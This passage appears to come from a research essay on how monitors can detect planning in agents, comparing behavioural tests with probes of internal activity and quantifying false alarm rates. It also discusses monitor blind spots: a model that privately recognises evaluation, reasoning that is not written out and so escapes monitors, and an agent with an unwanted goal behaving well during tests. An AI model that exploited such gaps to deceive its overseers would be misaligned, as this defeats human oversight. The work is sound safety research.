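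| Looking between options (VTE) | A comparison of the options | Conflicting habits, a search for cues, unsteady steering | The agent compares without moving its head | Miles and colleagues' classifier found about 80 percent of VTEs, judged against human raters |
| Redundant movement | A need for more computing time | A lost position, a late change of plan, accident | The plan is already good, or the network has no memory between steps | Thinking steps removed about 75 percent of the Sokoban network's early loops |
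| Length of written reasoning | A harder problem, on average | A copied style, or a model that has gone wrong | The model works out the answer before it writes | Correlations with human response times, which are not error rates |
| Hedging and backtracking | A decision that is still open | Imitated style, or a conflict inside the model | The model compares silently and writes confidently | Turns on 4.5 percent of steps with some doubt and 2.0 percent without, judged by a probe |
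| Flexible choice | Knowledge of what actions lead to | Stored predictions, replay, a learned response to such changes | The agent is carrying out an earlier plan, or has missed the change | In Russek and colleagues' simulations, no agent with only stored values passed the detour test |

None of the studies in the last column measured both a hit rate and a false alarm rate for planning in an agent that wasn't designed to plan. Jensen and colleagues' network comes closest to a perfect result, but only because it was designed to do nothing but plan during a pause, so the result would not carry over to a rat or a language model.

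Errors in detecting a sign also add to errors in interpreting it. In the earlier invented example, rats did VTE on 60 percent of deliberative laps and 10 percent of habitual ones, so seeing VTE multiplied the odds of deliberation by six. If a classifier detects 79 percent of VTEs and mislabels 7 percent of ordinary passes as VTE, a report of VTE multiplies the odds by only about 3.5.

If a monitor flags every response that backtracks even once, it is more likely to flag longer responses, including those where the model is confident. Boppana and colleagues give backtracking rates per step. If we treat the steps as independent, the monitor would flag 60 percent of the responses with some doubt and 33 percent of the confident ones at 20 steps, rising to 90 and 64 percent at 50 steps. A flag on a long response is therefore weaker evidence than a flag on a short one, and a monitor would do better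 to count changes of course per step. These figures also rely on a probe to measure confidence, and the probe may be wrong.

Good measurements would also need a lot of labelled decisions. Ruan and colleagues calculate how many successful runs they need before they can promise that their monitor rarely stops one. By the same arithmetic, someone who wants 95 percent confidence that a false alarm rate is below f needs at least

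$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

unplanned decisions, even if the monitor raises no false alarm on any of them. That means 59 decisions for a limit of 5 percent and 299 for a limit of 1 percent. Collecting 299 decisions is easy. Establishing that an agent planned none of them is much harder.

This lack of measurements extends beyond planning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new and their limits as poorly understood.

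### Tests that still use only behaviour

A monitor that can change the agent's situation can learn more than one that only watches, still without reading any internal activity. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) reports three experiments in which people navigated a maze where paths could become blocked. While the maze stayed the same, a model with stored predictions fitted their choices better than a planning model. In the test trials, some of which had blocked paths, the planning model fitted best in two of the three experiments. An observer who saw people only in the unchanged maze would have had little reason to think they were planning.

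The least intrusive test is to give the agent extra time to think before it has to act. A planner with an unfinished plan should then choose better and stop wasting moves, as the Sokoban network did, while a habit-follower should do what it would have done anyway. The test can't distinguish an agent that compares several plans from one that repairs a single plan. It also can't distinguish a habit-follower from a planner that finishes within one forward pass, since neither benefits from the extra time. For language models, extra time usually means extra text, so a model may improve because it has written down a useful fact, without having planned anything.

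Changing the penalty for waiting tests whether the agent weighs the benefit of a pause against the time it takes. As the penalty rises, a planner should drop the pauses that help it least and keep those before difficult, high-stakes choices. A habit-follower that pauses only as part of its routine should at first keep pausing as before, and losing the pauses should not make its choices worse. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) found that people adjusted as a planner should, gradually planning more in tasks where planning was worth the effort and less where it was not. They cut back further than the ideal balance of benefit and effort would justify.

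Any agent that learns from rewards will eventually do less of whatever is penalised, whether or not it was planning, so the total amount of pausing is less informative than which pauses remain. The agent also needs some way to find out about the penalty. A network that has stopped learning can't discover a new penalty by experience, which is why the Sokoban researchers trained new networks for each penalty level. An experimenter could tell a language model that every word is now penalised, but a shorter answer might then show only that the model follows instructions.

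A change of goal or layout tests what the agent knows about consequences. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) turned this idea into a score for artificial agents, and a later version of the test works like this:

1. The agent learns to move around a space with two exits. The first exit has the larger reward, so the agent learns to head for it from almost everywhere.
2. The experimenters change the rewards so that the second exit is better. The agent experiences this change only in the area around the first exit.
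3. They start the agent in other places and measure how much reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

After the change, a planner should head for the second exit from everywhere and lose nothing, while a habit-follower should keep heading for the first exit from places it has not revisited. According to *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), the size of the loss shows little beyond whether the agent adapted, because techniques unrelated to planning can also reduce the retraining an agent needs. An agent that uses stored predictions can pass some versions of the test, but it is more likely to fail when the layout changes.

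Finally, the experimenter can limit the agent's time. Hurrying a planner should worsen its unfamiliar choices more than its routine ones, but should barely affect an agent that acts from habit. For a language model, the equivalent is to cut off the written reasoning and demand an answer, as Boppana and colleagues did. If the answer is already good, the model may have recalled it or planned within the forward passes it had. A drop in quality is ambiguous too, because a hurried agent also has less time to look around or read the question.

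An experimenter can distinguish more agents by combining the tests. Suppose a reward changes, the agent learns of this away from the junction, and the experimenter then varies the time available. In the table, "new" means that an idealised agent switches to the option that is now better, and "old" means that it doesn't.

| Agent | Free time at the choice, no rest before it | Hurried choice, no rest before it | Hurried choice after a rest |
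|---|---|---|---|
| Plans slowly, and only at the choice | New | Old | Old |
| Plans within one forward pass | New | New | New |
| Uses stored predictions | New | New | New |
| Uses stored values, and replays experience only at rest | Old | Old | New |
| Follows a habit | Old | Old | Old |

A monitor can identify the slow planner because only that agent needs time at the choice itself. The agent that replays its experience behaves like a habit-follower until it has had a rest. The fast planner and the agent with stored predictions give identical results throughout, although changing the layout just before the choice could distinguish them. Even then, the monitor could not tell the fast planner from an agent whose stored predictions somehow kept up with every change.

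Real agents' behaviour will be less clear-cut than this, so one trial of each kind won't settle much. If the agent is a computer program, the experimenter can at least repeat the choice many times from the same starting state.

These tests assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model's internal activity indicated that it believed it was being evaluated, although it had not written this. An agent that recognises a sudden change of goal as a test could respond to the test itself, and an observer who saw only its actions and text might have no way to tell.

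### Monitors that read internal activity

Ruan and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitor directly, but for predicting failure rather than detecting planning. Three small language models worked on two tasks, crafting items in a text game and shopping on a simulated website, with 800 runs per model on each task. After each round, a monitor could stop a run that looked likely to fail.

One version of the monitor used a probe on the model's internal activity. Another used simple outward measures, such as the amount of text the agent had written, the number of earlier rounds with error messages, and the probability the model gave to the words of its action. A monitor strictly limited to behaviour would not have access to those probabilities.

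The researchers set both versions to spare about 95 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, then measured how much computation each saved. The gap was largest on the shopping task with Qwen3-1.7B, where the probe saved 41.6 percent and the outward measures saved 9.9 percent. On the crafting task with Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe saved 42.2 percent and the outward measures saved 24.8 percent. Adding the outward measures to the probe did not improve on the probe alone in any of the six combinations.

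Timing explains much of the difference. The outward measures did little better than chance in the first round and became useful only around round three or four, by which time more than a third of the runs had ended. The probe was often informative from the start, but for Llama-3.2-3B on the shopping task it was no use until after the second round.

The comparison is fair for monitors that use little compute, but it doesn't show how well a stronger behaviour-only monitor could do. Another language model that read the whole record of each run might notice a misunderstanding that a count of error messages would miss. Failure is also easier to learn to predict than planning, because each run ends with a clear label for whether it failed but none for which decisions the agent planned.

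Reading internal activity can also fail for technical reasons. Boppana and colleagues tried to predict a model's final answer with linear probes that each used activity from a single point in the text, and these did little better than chance. Probes that combined activity from all the text so far succeeded. Someone who had tried only the first kind could have concluded that the model had not yet settled on an answer.

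A probe can look only for things its designers have already thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a more open-ended method, which trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is better. This encourages informative descriptions but does not directly reward true ones, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

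*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents that use tools, reports that lie detectors' performance varies with the setting and the type of lie, and that a probe's score does not directly reveal what a model believes. Monitors that read internal activity need the same error-rate calculation as those that watch behaviour, with hit and false alarm rates measured in the setting where they will be used.

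The case for still developing monitors that read internal activity is that behaviour may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy internal monitors. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that, for this reason, the better of the two invented monitors caught 40 percent of planned decisions instead of 70, while its false alarm rate stayed at 5 percent. Its flags would then be right 47 percent of the time instead of 61.

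Using both kinds of monitor helps only if they miss different decisions. Two independent monitors that each miss 30 percent would together miss 9 percent. If each also had a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the combined rate would be almost 10 percent, and with a base rate of 10 percent about half of all flags would be right. Ruan and colleagues' result is discouraging here because their outward measures added nothing to the probe.

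### Knowing that an agent plans, but not what for

Even a monitor that made no mistakes would show only that an agent had planned, not the goal of the plan. Its output would be the same for the maze agent that searches for doors and the one that searches for red things.

Behaviour gives some evidence about an agent's goals, but it can also mislead. Arghal and colleagues gave their grid-walking agent a choice between two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67 percent of runs, whereas an agent that didn't care about keys would collect it in about half. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association interfered with the goal in its instructions. An observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude instead that the agent wanted keys. The preference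 could matter in a new setting under either explanation, but the remedy might differ.

In principle, an experimenter could identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone by designing enough environments and observing the agent in each. Arghal and colleagues note that this requires strong assumptions, including that the agent sees everything relevant, pursues its goal as well as possible, and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that these assumptions hold for language model agents. An agent with an unwanted goal might also behave well during the experiments because doing so served that goal, and a better planner could do this more easily.
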